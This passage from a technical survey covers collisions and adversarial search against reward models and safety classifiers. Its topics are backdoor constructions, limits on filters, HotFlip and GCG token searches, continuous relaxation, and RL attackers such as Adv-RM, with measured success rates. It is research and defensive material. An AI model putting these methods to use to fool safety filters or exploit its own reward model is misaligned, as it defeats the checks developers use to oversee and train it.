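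These tests are strong evidence about ordinary text but weaker evidence about adversarial text, because nobody optimised the prompts to make their states more similar. Five billion pairs is a tiny sample, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 10²⁰ pairs of two-token texts alone. The tests also used general language models, not reward models or safety classifiers.

Von Strauss looked for where injectivity breaks down in practice, using prompts from 100,000 texts and models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. The study rounded the hidden states themselves (activation quantisation). No two states were identical in the 16-bit format the models ran in, or after rounding to 8 bits. After rounding to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

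A short calculation explains the difference. If R is the largest absolute value of any coordinate in a layer, rounding to b bits uses steps of size

δ = 2R / (2ᵇ − 1),

so the steps at 4 bits are 17 times as coarse as at 8 bits. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and therefore moves a state with d coordinates by at most √d · δ/2. Two states that are m apart cannot merge if each moves by less than m/2, so there are no collisions as long as δ < m/√d, where m is the distance between the two closest states. Von Strauss found that the 8-bit results were consistent with this condition in every layer, and that the condition failed at 4 bits in the deeper layers, where the collisions appeared.

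The count of 1,713 probably overstates the problem for a well-engineered 4-bit system. Von Strauss used one range for each layer, although finer schemes exist, so a single extreme value makes every step in that layer coarser. Compressing the weights is also much less harmful than compressing the states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, presumably because compressed weights change which state a text gets without forcing the states onto a coarse grid.

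### From distinct states to distinct scores

Neither paper covers the last step of a scorer, the linear layer r = w · h + b, so the argument in this part is an inference from their method.

Two different states h₁ and h₂ tie when w · (h₁ − h₂) = 0. The vectors w that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has no volume. If w were drawn from a continuous distribution independently of the states, then with probability 1 no two texts with different states would tie.

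Training a real reward model changes w and the other parameters together, so the argument has to cover all of them. The difference between two scores is a real-analytic function of all the parameters. It is not zero everywhere, because it equals ‖h₁ − h₂‖² > 0 when the other parameters separate the two states and w = h₁ − h₂. Ties therefore occur only on a set of parameters with zero volume. Von Strauss proved that training preserves this kind of property as long as no update maps a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume. Gradient descent on a smooth loss, such as the Bradley–Terry loss, should normally meet that condition.

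The same reasoning works for a safety classifier that compares the logits u and v for "unsafe" and "safe". Each logit is a linear function of the state, so u − v is one too, and turning it into a probability keeps different values different. In exact arithmetic, then, a typical trained scorer gives no two texts the same score and has no exact collisions at all. (A scorer that cuts off its scores at some maximum would be an exception, since cutting off is not a smooth operation.)

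The theorem excludes only collisions at a tolerance of exactly zero, so it is much less reassuring than it sounds. The rule that separates the classes might need hundreds of digits of each score, which no operator has. Real scorers round, and a tie between two rounded scores is a near collision between the exact ones, which the theorem does not exclude.

Distance between hidden states gives little protection against near collisions in score. In the Llama-3.1-8B test, the closest pair of final states was 0.620 apart in 4,096 dimensions. For a random unit vector w, the scores of that pair would typically differ by 0.620/√4096, or about 0.01. An adversary can make the gap smaller by searching for pairs whose difference is nearly perpendicular to w.

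The scores of good answers can also be very close together. If the 1.1 trillion versions of the sensible answer had scores spread evenly over a range of 20 points, neighbouring scores would be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ apart. Any disallowed output that scored inside that range would have almost the same score as an allowed one. It is therefore more useful to search a trained scorer for near collisions, at a tolerance larger than the rounding step, because exact ties mostly reflect the number format.

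### An existence proof that gives no way to search

Some theorems guarantee that an input with a desired property exists without showing where it is. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many standard parts of transformers, and GPT-style transformers as a whole, are surjective, meaning they can produce every possible output vector.

The case of a single layer shows how such a proof can work. Many transformers wrap each layer f so that it computes

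g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a limited length. Because LN(x) is limited, f(LN(x)) never exceeds some size M. Pick any target y and consider the map that sends x to y − f(LN(x)). It sends the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. That point satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)), which rearranges to g(x) = y.

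For a scorer built this way, some input therefore reaches the same state as an allowed answer, or any other state with the same score. But the input is a list of arbitrary vectors that usually doesn't correspond to any sequence of tokens. A judge can't classify an input that isn't text, so this is not a collision. Real texts form a finite set and cannot reach every point of a continuous space. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that surjectivity does not mean anyone can find the input with a feasible amount of computation.

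### Networks in which collisions exist but some algorithms cannot find them

A cryptographic hash function compresses long inputs to short outputs, so collisions must exist. Cryptographers try to design these functions so that no efficient algorithm can find a collision, a property called collision resistance. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether simple neural networks can have this property.

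Benedetti and colleagues study a network whose input has n entries, each +1 or −1. The network multiplies the input by a random matrix with m rows, then applies an activation function that turns each of the m resulting numbers into +1 or −1. If m is smaller than n, there are more inputs (2ⁿ) than outputs (2ᵐ), so collisions must exist. To exclude trivial cases, they require the two colliding inputs to differ in at least a fixed fraction of their entries.

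The search is easy for some activation functions. Suppose the activation is constant above some level κ. If all m numbers are above κ for both inputs, the two outputs are the same. The algorithm sets the entries one at a time. On an initial block, it gives the two inputs opposite signs to make them different enough. After that, it gives both inputs the same sign, chosen using the average of exp(−λsᵢ) over the current values sᵢ, where λ is a constant. Low values dominate this average, so the algorithm favors signs that raise them. Benedetti and colleagues proved that the algorithm succeeds with constant probability when the ratio α = m/n is small enough and κ is at most a constant times 1/√α.

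Safety classifiers have a similar flat region where their probabilities round to exactly 1.

The search becomes hard for online algorithms when the activation keeps changing sign. An online algorithm sees the matrix one column at a time and must fix the matching entry of both inputs before it sees the next column. Suppose each of the m activations flips sign at K random thresholds spread between −κ and κ. For any fixed α below 1, if κ and K are large enough and K is odd, every online algorithm succeeds with probability at most 2^(−cαn) for some constant c > 0.

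The reason is a pattern in the set of solutions called the *overlap gap*. Two collisions of the same network may be nearly identical or quite different, but there is a middle band of similarity such that, for a suitable number r, no group of r collisions has all its pairs inside the band.

An online algorithm that worked well would produce such a group. Suppose r networks have matrices that share their first columns and are independent after that. The algorithm makes the same choices on the shared columns and unrelated choices on the rest, so the similarity between its r answers depends on how many columns are shared, and that number can be chosen to put the similarity in the forbidden band. The overlap gap also holds across such related networks, so the algorithm almost never succeeds on all r of them. If it succeeded on a single network with probability p, it would succeed on all r with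 probability at least pʳ, so p must be tiny.

An overlap gap doesn't stop every algorithm. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025), Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues note that systems of linear equations can have the same kind of disconnected solutions, yet Gaussian elimination solves these systems quickly. The 2026 paper conjectures that no polynomial-time algorithm finds collisions in suitable networks of this kind, but its proof covers only online algorithms. Most collision searches on text are not online, because they can change any token at any time. The theorem also requires a single layer with random weights, while a scorer has many layers with trained weights.

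Even if the proof covered all algorithms and deep trained networks, it would not transfer directly to scorers, because their output is too small. The network in the theorem has m output bits, where m grows with the input size. A 16-bit scorer always has 16 bits, which is too few for any scorer to be collision resistant in the cryptographic sense. If its scores were evenly spread, a searcher would need about 320 random outputs on average to find two with the same score, and fewer if the scores cluster.

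The search can be hard because the two outputs must come from different classes, a requirement that these theorems don't include. The searcher needs a disallowed output whose score training failed to separate from the allowed scores, and such outputs might be rare. The 2025 paper distinguishes between finding any two inputs that collide and finding a partner for a fixed input. The first is never harder, since any solution to the second also solves it. Similarly, it is easier to match the score of any allowed output than that of a particular one.

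### Weaknesses that someone has hidden on purpose

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a classifier can have failures near every input even though every feasible search of a certain kind finds none. In the paper's setup, a customer pays an untrustworthy supplier to train a classifier, and the supplier adds a backdoor. Anyone who holds a secret key can then change any input slightly and get whatever classification they want.

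One of their results applies to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A tester who can submit inputs and see the outputs, but lacks the key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. If the original is a safety classifier that makes no mistakes, then after the supplier adds the backdoor, every disallowed text has a slightly altered version that the classifier accepts. The alteration must also leave the text disallowed, which is harder to arrange with words than with a few digits in a loan application. The two classifiers differ on each of these threshold failures, so no black-box search can feasibly find any of them, however well designed.

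This guarantee doesn't extend to a tester who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second construction for that case, which covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random features. The supplier trains on the customer's data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard assumptions about the hardness of lattice problems or of finding hidden structure in random data, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even given the weights and the training data. They left open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods, so the result doesn't establish such a backdoor for a transformer-based scorer.

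Both constructions need a dishonest supplier who controls the training randomness or the finished model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that corrupting the training labels is not enough. If ordinary training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule for recognising it. If that rule is too hard for any efficient learner, the attacker's own training will also fail.

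Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result is good news for a developer who trains a scorer in-house on labels from outside raters, because the raters cannot use labels alone to hide a cryptographically protected weakness. It is less helpful to someone searching for collisions, because Kaneko's defender already has many examples of the trigger, while a searcher is still looking for the first one. The result also concerns deliberately planted weaknesses, whereas most errors of an ordinary scorer probably come from gaps in its training data.

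### When no efficient filter can separate the classes

Other theorems assume that the filter has limited computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies external filters that check a language model's prompts or outputs. Its main theorem, which concerns prompts, assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut even with many computers. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

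The assumption about speed is realistic, since operators usually want a filter that uses much less compute than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result for filters that run in any polynomial time. In one, the harmful source and the model share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the other, the filter also has the model's public key, and the proof needs public-key encryption.

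These theorems imply that if a filter compares a score with a cut-off and accepts 99% of the innocent prompts, it must also accept very nearly 99% of the harmful ones, because any sizeable difference would be a way to tell the two sources apart. The same holds at every cut-off, so the score distributions of innocent and harmful prompts are almost identical, and near collisions are normal.

However, the theorems only show that such language models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof does not imply that a normally trained model would do the same. They argue that the result is still a warning, because flaws in cryptographic systems have often looked contrived until someone exploited them.

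Their theorem on outputs is stronger in one respect. For every language model, there exist a second model with a similar running time and a standard of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the models, again assuming time-lock puzzles exist.

The theorem's weak point is its standard of harm, which comes from the construction and which no efficient procedure can apply. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful outputs were easy to recognise, a filter would be easy to build. In most collision searches, a reference judge can label an output in a reasonable time. If the judge is a program, a scorer that ran the same program would have no collisions, so the theorem doesn't apply. It could apply to outputs whose harm appears only when someone acts on them,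 such as a complex business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A collision search would be of little use for such outputs, since nobody could label them.

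## Experiments that search with gradients and token substitutions

Researchers worked out how to search for collisions on images before they tried text. Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible classifier for ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes. The classifier predicts a class from 1,000 logits and does not use the other numbers in its final layer. The team combined the logits of one photo with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photo but had exactly the logits of the first. The classifier mislabelled 29.5% of the validation images, similar to the 28.7% and 30.4% for two standard networks. The team also used gradient search to produce the same kind of image for ResNet152, a standard network that cannot run backwards, though the logits matched only approximately.

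*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* argues that networks overlook meaningful changes to an input because the usual training loss gives them no reason to use further evidence once they can predict the label. In one test, the researchers added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and its position revealed the digit. A network trained on these images made almost no training errors, but it got 57% of the test images wrong once the pixel was gone. Adding a loss term that penalises class information in the outputs the classifier ignores cut the error to 35%. A reward model could fail in the same way if, say, a confident tone were enough to predict most of its training labels.

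### Moving along a level set

Most classifiers can't be run backwards from an output to an input. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) searches these classifiers using only gradients. Its algorithm, Level Set Traversal, starts from a photo of one class and moves towards a photo of another while keeping the classifier's confidence in the first class almost constant.

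It relies on the gradient being perpendicular to the level set. Let x(t) be a path along which the confidence f stays at c. Differentiating f(x(t)) = c gives ∇f · x′(t) = 0, so the path always runs at right angles to the gradient. At each step, the algorithm computes Δ, the difference between the target photo and the current image, and g, the gradient of the classifier's loss for the first class, which lies along the same line as ∇f. It removes the part of Δ that lies along g and moves a fraction η of what remains:

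x_new = x + η ( Δ − (g · Δ / ‖g‖²) g ).

If Δ = (3, 4) and g = (0, 1), the part of Δ along g is (0, 4), so the image moves in the direction (3, 0). Because level sets curve, a straight step drifts off them, so the algorithm adds a small correction along −g, which raises the confidence again. It stops if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

In one run, a photo of a goose gradually became a photo of a Scottish terrier while a ResNet-50 classifier remained highly confident that the image showed a goose. The team repeated this with about 1,000 starting photos and five targets for each. For this network, the final images were almost indistinguishable from the targets. The classifier's confidence averaged 0.96 even on simple blends of a starting photo and its final image. These are near collisions because the confidence varies a little as the image changes.

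A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Keeping an ImageNet classifier's 1,000 logits constant rules out at most 1,000 directions of movement at each point, while keeping a single score constant rules out only one. A search therefore has even more directions available when the scorer has a single output.

### Training against small changes can make the problem worse

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to ignore small alterations, but the model may also learn to ignore changes that matter. Balasubramanian and colleagues mixed each starting photo with two of its final images in varying proportions and measured the model's confidence in the starting class. The average was 0.56 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.83 for an adversarially trained one, even though the second was less confident about the original photos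 (0.88 against 0.99). For another network, DeiT-S, adversarial training instead lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59, and the final images kept visible traces of the starting photo.

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) altered images of handwritten digits to resemble a different digit, without using any classifier, and asked 40 people what they saw. The alterations changed the digit people saw in 55% of cases when only a few pixels were changed, and in 21% when each pixel was changed only slightly.

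On the successful few-pixel images, an ordinary classifier agreed with the people 54% of the time. A classifier designed to withstand few-pixel changes agreed only 38% of the time, because it tended to keep predicting the original digit. This comparison rests on about 55 images. Another robust classifier reached 58%, so robustness doesn't have to reduce agreement. The risk also applies to text. A developer who trains a reward model to give paraphrases equal scores will create collisions if some of the "paraphrases" reverse the meaning.

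### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Text changes by whole tokens, so a search has to choose among token substitutions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 100-token answer has about 12.8 million possible single-token substitutions, and scoring them all would take one run of the scorer for each.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, replaced most of those runs with an estimate. A language model represents each token by a vector, called its embedding, and the score changes smoothly as the embeddings change. One forward pass through the scorer gives the score s, and one backward pass gives the gradient ∇s for the embedding at every position. The estimated effect of a swap is then

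(e_new − e_old) · ∇s,

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. This would be exact if the score were a linear function of the embedding. Real scorers are not linear, and a swap is a long jump, so the estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose a reward model grades answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" It gives "Canberra." a reward of 9 and "It is Sydney, mate." a reward of 5. The search may change only the last word of the second answer, and that word's embedding (e₁, e₂) determines the reward, r = 5e₁ + e₂ − e₁². The word "mate" has the embedding (1, 1), where the gradient is (5 − 2e₁, 1) = (3, 1).

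| Replacement for "mate" | Embedding | Estimated reward | Exact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "officially" | (4, 1) | 14 | 5 |
| "certainly" | (3, 2) | 12 | 8 |
| "indeed" | (2, 3) | 10 | 9 |
| "naturally" | (1, 5.5) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| "perhaps" | (0, 2) | 3 | 2 |

For "certainly", the estimate is 5 + (3 − 1, 2 − 1) · (3, 1) = 12. A search with a shortlist of three keeps "officially", "certainly" and "indeed", then runs the scorer on each. "Officially" has the best estimate but adds nothing to the score, because the −e₁² term cancels the gain. With "indeed", the answer scores 9, the same as "Canberra", but still names the wrong city, so the search has found an exact collision.

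"Naturally" would have been a better choice in a search for the highest reward, but it was not on the shortlist. The next round would consider it again. That round starts from "indeed", where the gradient is (1, 1), and "naturally" now has the best estimate, 10.5.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their method on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made it choose a wrong topic with a confidence of 0.9 on more than 90% of the articles. People could still read the altered articles, and their median accuracy in identifying the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Whole words were harder to change because a swap can alter the text's true class, as when "bad" replaces "good" in a film review. The team therefore allowed only swaps between similar words of the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they fooled a sentiment classifier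 on just 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

### Greedy coordinate search

Greedy coordinate search repeats this procedure at every position in the text. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes the best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. In each round, the program computes the gradient at every position and lists the most promising replacements for each token. It then runs the model on a set of candidate texts and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Testing 256 candidates a round takes 50,000 times fewer forward passes than scoring all 12.8 million swaps.

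A greedy search can get stuck when two swaps help together but neither helps alone. Beam search reduces this problem by carrying several versions of the text forward from each round instead of one.

Researchers first used Greedy Coordinate Gradient on prompts. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) adapted it to search for the answers that a reward model scores highest and lowest. (For one-token answers, the team could score the whole vocabulary instead.) Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical. The adapted program minimises the squared error between the reward and a target value, so setting the target to the reward of an acceptable answer makes it search for collisions.

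Reward gradients can be unreliable for choosing individual tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses them to steer a language model towards better answers, found that they were sometimes noisy or inconsistent with meaning. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their gradient-based scores made the text unstable, so the method always takes the highest-scoring token. In a collision search, a bad gradient wastes forward passes and can make the search miss a collision, but it can't produce a false match because the program checks each candidate's actual score.

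### Continuous relaxation

Another approach temporarily allows the search to use mixtures of words. At each position t, the program stores a list of numbers z_t, one for each word in the vocabulary, and turns them into weights:

weights = softmax(z_t / τ).

Softmax takes the exponential of each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The scorer then receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. The weights change smoothly, so the program can improve all positions at once by ordinary gradient ascent.

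The temperature τ controls how close each mixture is to a single word. If three words have the values 2, 1 and 0, their weights at τ = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.25, they are 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003, so the mixture consists almost entirely of the first word.

At the end, the program has to turn the mixtures back into real words. It works from left to right, trying the few highest-weighted words at each position while the positions to the left hold real words and those to the right still hold mixtures. A beam search keeps the best-scoring versions. Song and colleagues found that simply taking the highest-weighted word at each position gives poor results because it ignores the neighbouring words. If the score can still improve, the program turns the real words back into slightly softened mixtures and starts again.

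A high-scoring mixture doesn't count as a collision, because it isn't text. Scorers may also behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026), which uses reward gradients to guide text generation, concludes that the gradients are reliable only if the reward model receives real tokens at the uncertain positions. With that precaution, the gradient methods did better on every benchmark tested than picking the best of several random samples. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tried both kinds of input on process reward models, first optimising free vectors and then adding an entropy term that forces the vectors to be actual tokens.

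### Semantic collisions

Song and colleagues brought these methods together in 2020 to look for semantic collisions, which are unrelated texts that a model judges to be similar. For an input x, they look for a text c that maximises

(1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c),

where S is the model's similarity score, P(c) is the probability that a language model gives to c, and β sets the importance of fluency. With β = 0, the search is free to produce nonsense. The team called these collisions "aggressive". For "natural" collisions, a language model proposed the words one at a time, and the search nudged its choices towards a high similarity score.

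To keep c unrelated to x, the team banned the content words of x and the 500 to 2,000 words that the attacked model rated most similar. On an automatic measure of shared meaning that runs from −1 to 1, real paraphrases in one dataset averaged 0.66, while the collisions had negative averages. No human judges labelled the collisions, which matters little for nonsense but leaves some doubt about whether the fluent ones are unrelated to x.

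The experiments covered four tasks:

- **Paraphrase detection.** On pairs of questions from the website Quora, the model judged aggressive collisions to be paraphrases with an average confidence of 97%. One of them answered a question about cannabis oil and cancer with a jumble of words that began with paying off a mortgage.
- **Document retrieval.** The team inserted a collision into documents that ranked between 900 and 1,000 for a query. The median rank rose from about 1,000 to about 10.
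- **Suggested replies.** The model chose the aggressive collision over the real candidate replies in more than 99% of dialogues, and the natural collision in about 86%.
- **Summarisation.** The model picked the aggressive collision as the most important sentence of a news article 99.4% of the time. For natural collisions, this fell to 30.4%.

A plain HotFlip search did worse than the relaxed search on every task. It moved none of the documents into the top ten, while the relaxed search moved about half. Aggressive collisions scored higher on average than the genuine paraphrases, replies and summaries. Most of them are therefore probably inversions, and an upper limit on the score might catch some.

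The aggressive collisions were nonsense and easy to filter out. The team used a language model to measure how surprising each text was, and a limit that removed 90% of these collisions removed no real text from either paraphrase dataset. But a limit that removed 90% of the natural collisions would also have removed 95% of the real text in one dataset and 21% in the other.

Collisions carried over only between closely related models. On one paraphrase task, 64.5% of the aggressive collisions also worked on a second BERT model trained with a different random seed. None worked on RoBERTa, which was pretrained differently. Such a collision is therefore evidence about one scorer, or at most one family of scorers, and is weak evidence about whether the two texts are hard to tell apart.

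### Five kinds of edit against three kinds of scorer

The scorers tested in 2020 were small, and none was a reward model. Tamber and colleagues tested a retriever (which finds passages for a query), a reranker (which sorts those passages), and a reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B. They used five kinds of edit. Three are searches that change a bad text step by step, using random typing errors and word shuffles, token swaps guided by HotFlip gradients, or swaps suggested by a masked language model, which fills in blanks from context. The other two insert an unrelated sentence or the query itself.

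The three searches tested 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, or up to about 131,000 candidates per text. For the reward model, the team chose 100 prompts on which every model they compared originally ranked the good response above all three bad ones. A search succeeded if the edited bad response scored higher than the good one. A passage edit succeeded if it made an irrelevant passage rank first for its query, and a sentence insertion succeeded if it raised a good text's score by any amount.

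The table shows percentage success rates before and after adversarial training that combined random edits, gradient swaps, insertions and small changes to the embeddings.

| Edit | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 99.7 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 80.8 | 93.3 → 62.7 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 100 → 100 | 97.9 → 94.5 | 95.3 → 64.7 |
| Masked-model swaps | 100 → 100 | 93.8 → 92.4 | 99.3 → 97.0 |
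| Inserted sentence | 31.2 → 10.4 | 21.1 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 0.03 |
| Inserted query | 4.3 → 1.3 | 3.1 → 0.03 | not tested |

Combined training helped the reward model most. Afterwards, gradient-guided swaps failed on about a third of the responses, and the average search took 272 steps instead of 94, counting each failed search as 512 steps. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed (63.3% before, 62.9% after). But masked-model swaps, which were not part of the training, still succeeded on 97.0% of the responses. Training heavily on gradient swaps alone reduced their success rate to 42.0%, but reduced that of masked-model swaps only to 89.7%.

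Some of the 97.0% reported for masked-model swaps may be responses that deserved their higher score. These swaps usually produce readable text, and a readable swap may correct a mistake in a bad response. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge this for single swaps, where a small rise in score can be legitimate. The benchmark's labels apply to the original responses, and nobody relabelled the edited ones. Gradient-guided swaps tend to turn a response into gibberish, so they are less likely to improve it.

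Larger or more accurate reward models were not reliably safer. The team also tested three Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained on 26 million comparisons. Gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 86.3% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Success rates depend heavily on how many candidates the search tries, so a small search can make a defence look stronger than it is. For the retriever, adversarial training against random edits cut the success rate of a smaller search using such edits from 72.2% to 9.3%. With 16 times as many candidates, the rate fell only from 99.7% to 78.0%.

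These searches look for inversions, but they also produce near collisions. If 70 swaps close a gap of 5 points, each swap adds about 0.07 points on average, so the last text that scores below the good response and the first that scores above it are both likely to score close to it.

### Whether ordinary generation reaches such text

A gradient search with full access to the weights comes close to measuring the worst case. Hiding the weights would offer limited protection, because the masked-model swaps use only scores, and they beat gradient swaps against the untrained reward model in about half as many steps. Both searches assume that someone can submit any text. This is realistic for a search engine, since anyone can publish a web page, but less so for a reward model, which usually scores text from the developer's own language model.

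An ordinary language model almost never writes the gibberish that these searches find. If a response contains 40 out-of-place tokens and the model gives each a probability of one in a million, it will write that exact response with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁴⁰. Many other strings of gibberish may score just as well, but policy optimisation can reinforce one only if the model samples it. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to find high-scoring gibberish. To do this, they had to scramble the mapping between its tokens and the reward model's, so that its ordinary sentences became nonsense when passed to the reward model.

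Still, the weaknesses that gibberish exposes may overlap with those that matter in training. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by policy optimisation, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a reward model hardened by the combined adversarial training at high strength. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the two models' answers. With the weaker of two penalties for drifting from the starting model, it preferred the model trained with the hardened reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and the model trained with the ordinary one in 42.5%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. The hardened reward model also led to less drift.

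The gains are small but statistically significant, and better accuracy doesn't easily explain them. The hardened reward model had a slightly higher loss than the ordinary one on held-out comparisons, and its benchmark accuracy was almost the same (67.1% against 66.9%). Training it to resist strange edits therefore seems to have removed some faults that a language model could exploit with ordinary sentences.

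## Experiments that train a language model to find collisions

Gradient and substitution searches edit one text at a time. Another approach is to train a second language model, the attacker, to write the outputs. The attacker writes several answers to a prompt, the scorer grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Developers use the same procedure, policy optimisation, to improve their language models.

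Suppose the attacker writes four answers that earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The algorithm that Bukharin and colleagues use compares each reward with the average of the other three, which gives the answers "advantages" of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and +4. It then moves the attacker's parameters in the direction

A₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + … + A₄ ∇log π(y₄ | x),

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer yᵢ and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the attacker writes it. All the gradients belong to the attacker. The scorer contributes only four numbers, so the search also works on a scorer whose weights are hidden.

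Once trained, the attacker can produce outputs for new prompts as quickly as any language model writes text. But it learns only from the outputs it writes during training, and it tends to repeat whatever trick worked first, so a successful attacker may expose one fault and miss many others.

### Rewarding only bad answers

If the attacker's reward is just the score, the attacker can raise it by writing better answers. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by training a language model against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They checked the reward model's rankings against those of a larger reward model. The over-optimised language model produced a successful attack on only 7.6% of test prompts. Its answers were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

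The attacker's reward therefore has to depend on the output's class as well as its score. This is simple if the true class is known. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), the attacker corrupts steps of reasoning, and its reward depends on both the scorer's output and whether the step is valid. Open-ended answers can't be checked this way, so Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model as a substitute.

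Their method, Adv-RM, uses the target reward model's score r₁ and the second model's score r₂, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold T(x) is the average r₁ of the starting model's ordinary answers to prompt x. The attacker earns

- r₁ − λ r₂ if r₁ > T(x),
- r₁ − C otherwise,

where the team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for the weight λ, and C is a large constant, 25 in the experiments. Below the threshold, the attacker can earn more only by raising the target's score. Above it, the attacker gains most by lowering the second model's score.

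The table applies this rule to three invented answers, with T(x) = 0 and λ = 10. Each of the last two columns changes one part of the rule.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Full reward | With λ = 1 | Without the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a very high score from the target | 4 | 1 | −6 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad, with a low score from the second model only | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Bad, with low scores from both models | −2 | −3 | −27 | −27 | 28 |

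The full rule favours the second answer, which is the kind the search is meant to find. With λ = 1, the good answer gets the highest reward because the two models disagree about how good it is. Without the threshold, the attacker gets the highest reward by writing text that both models reject.

The team's ablation, which removed one component at a time, fits this explanation. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time on training prompts. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights and to 0% without the threshold. It fell to 73.3% without a final filter that keeps only outputs where the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.

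These rates come from a synthetic test with a strict criterion. The target had to score the output above the average ordinary answer, while the judge had to score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average (roughly the worst 2.5% if scores follow a bell curve). On new prompts, Adv-RM met this criterion every time. Replacing words with synonyms never met it, although 18.8% of those attacks reversed the judge's ranking. Rewriting answers in other styles, such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose, failed even on that looser criterion. Both methods had at least 50 tries per prompt, compared with four for Adv-RM, but they mostly preserve meaning and so rarely turn a good answer into a bad one.

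In this test, the target and the second model were trained on the same comparisons, and only the order of the data differed. Some of the target's faults must therefore have arisen by chance in its training run.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the attacker's output to an ordinary answer but the judge preferred the ordinary answer. The table gives success rates in percent.

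| Target and attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork-Gemma 27B** | | | |
| Word substitution | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Over-optimisation | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| **Llama-Nemotron 70B** | | | |
| Word substitution | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Over-optimisation | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| **Nemotron 340B** | | | |
| Word substitution | 18 | 38 | 2 |
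| Over-optimisation | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The judges disagree most about Adv-RM's outputs for Llama-Nemotron 70B. The success rate is 24% when Llama 405B judges them and 83% when people do. Sampling error can't explain this gap, since the standard errors are about 4 points for Llama 405B and 5 for people.

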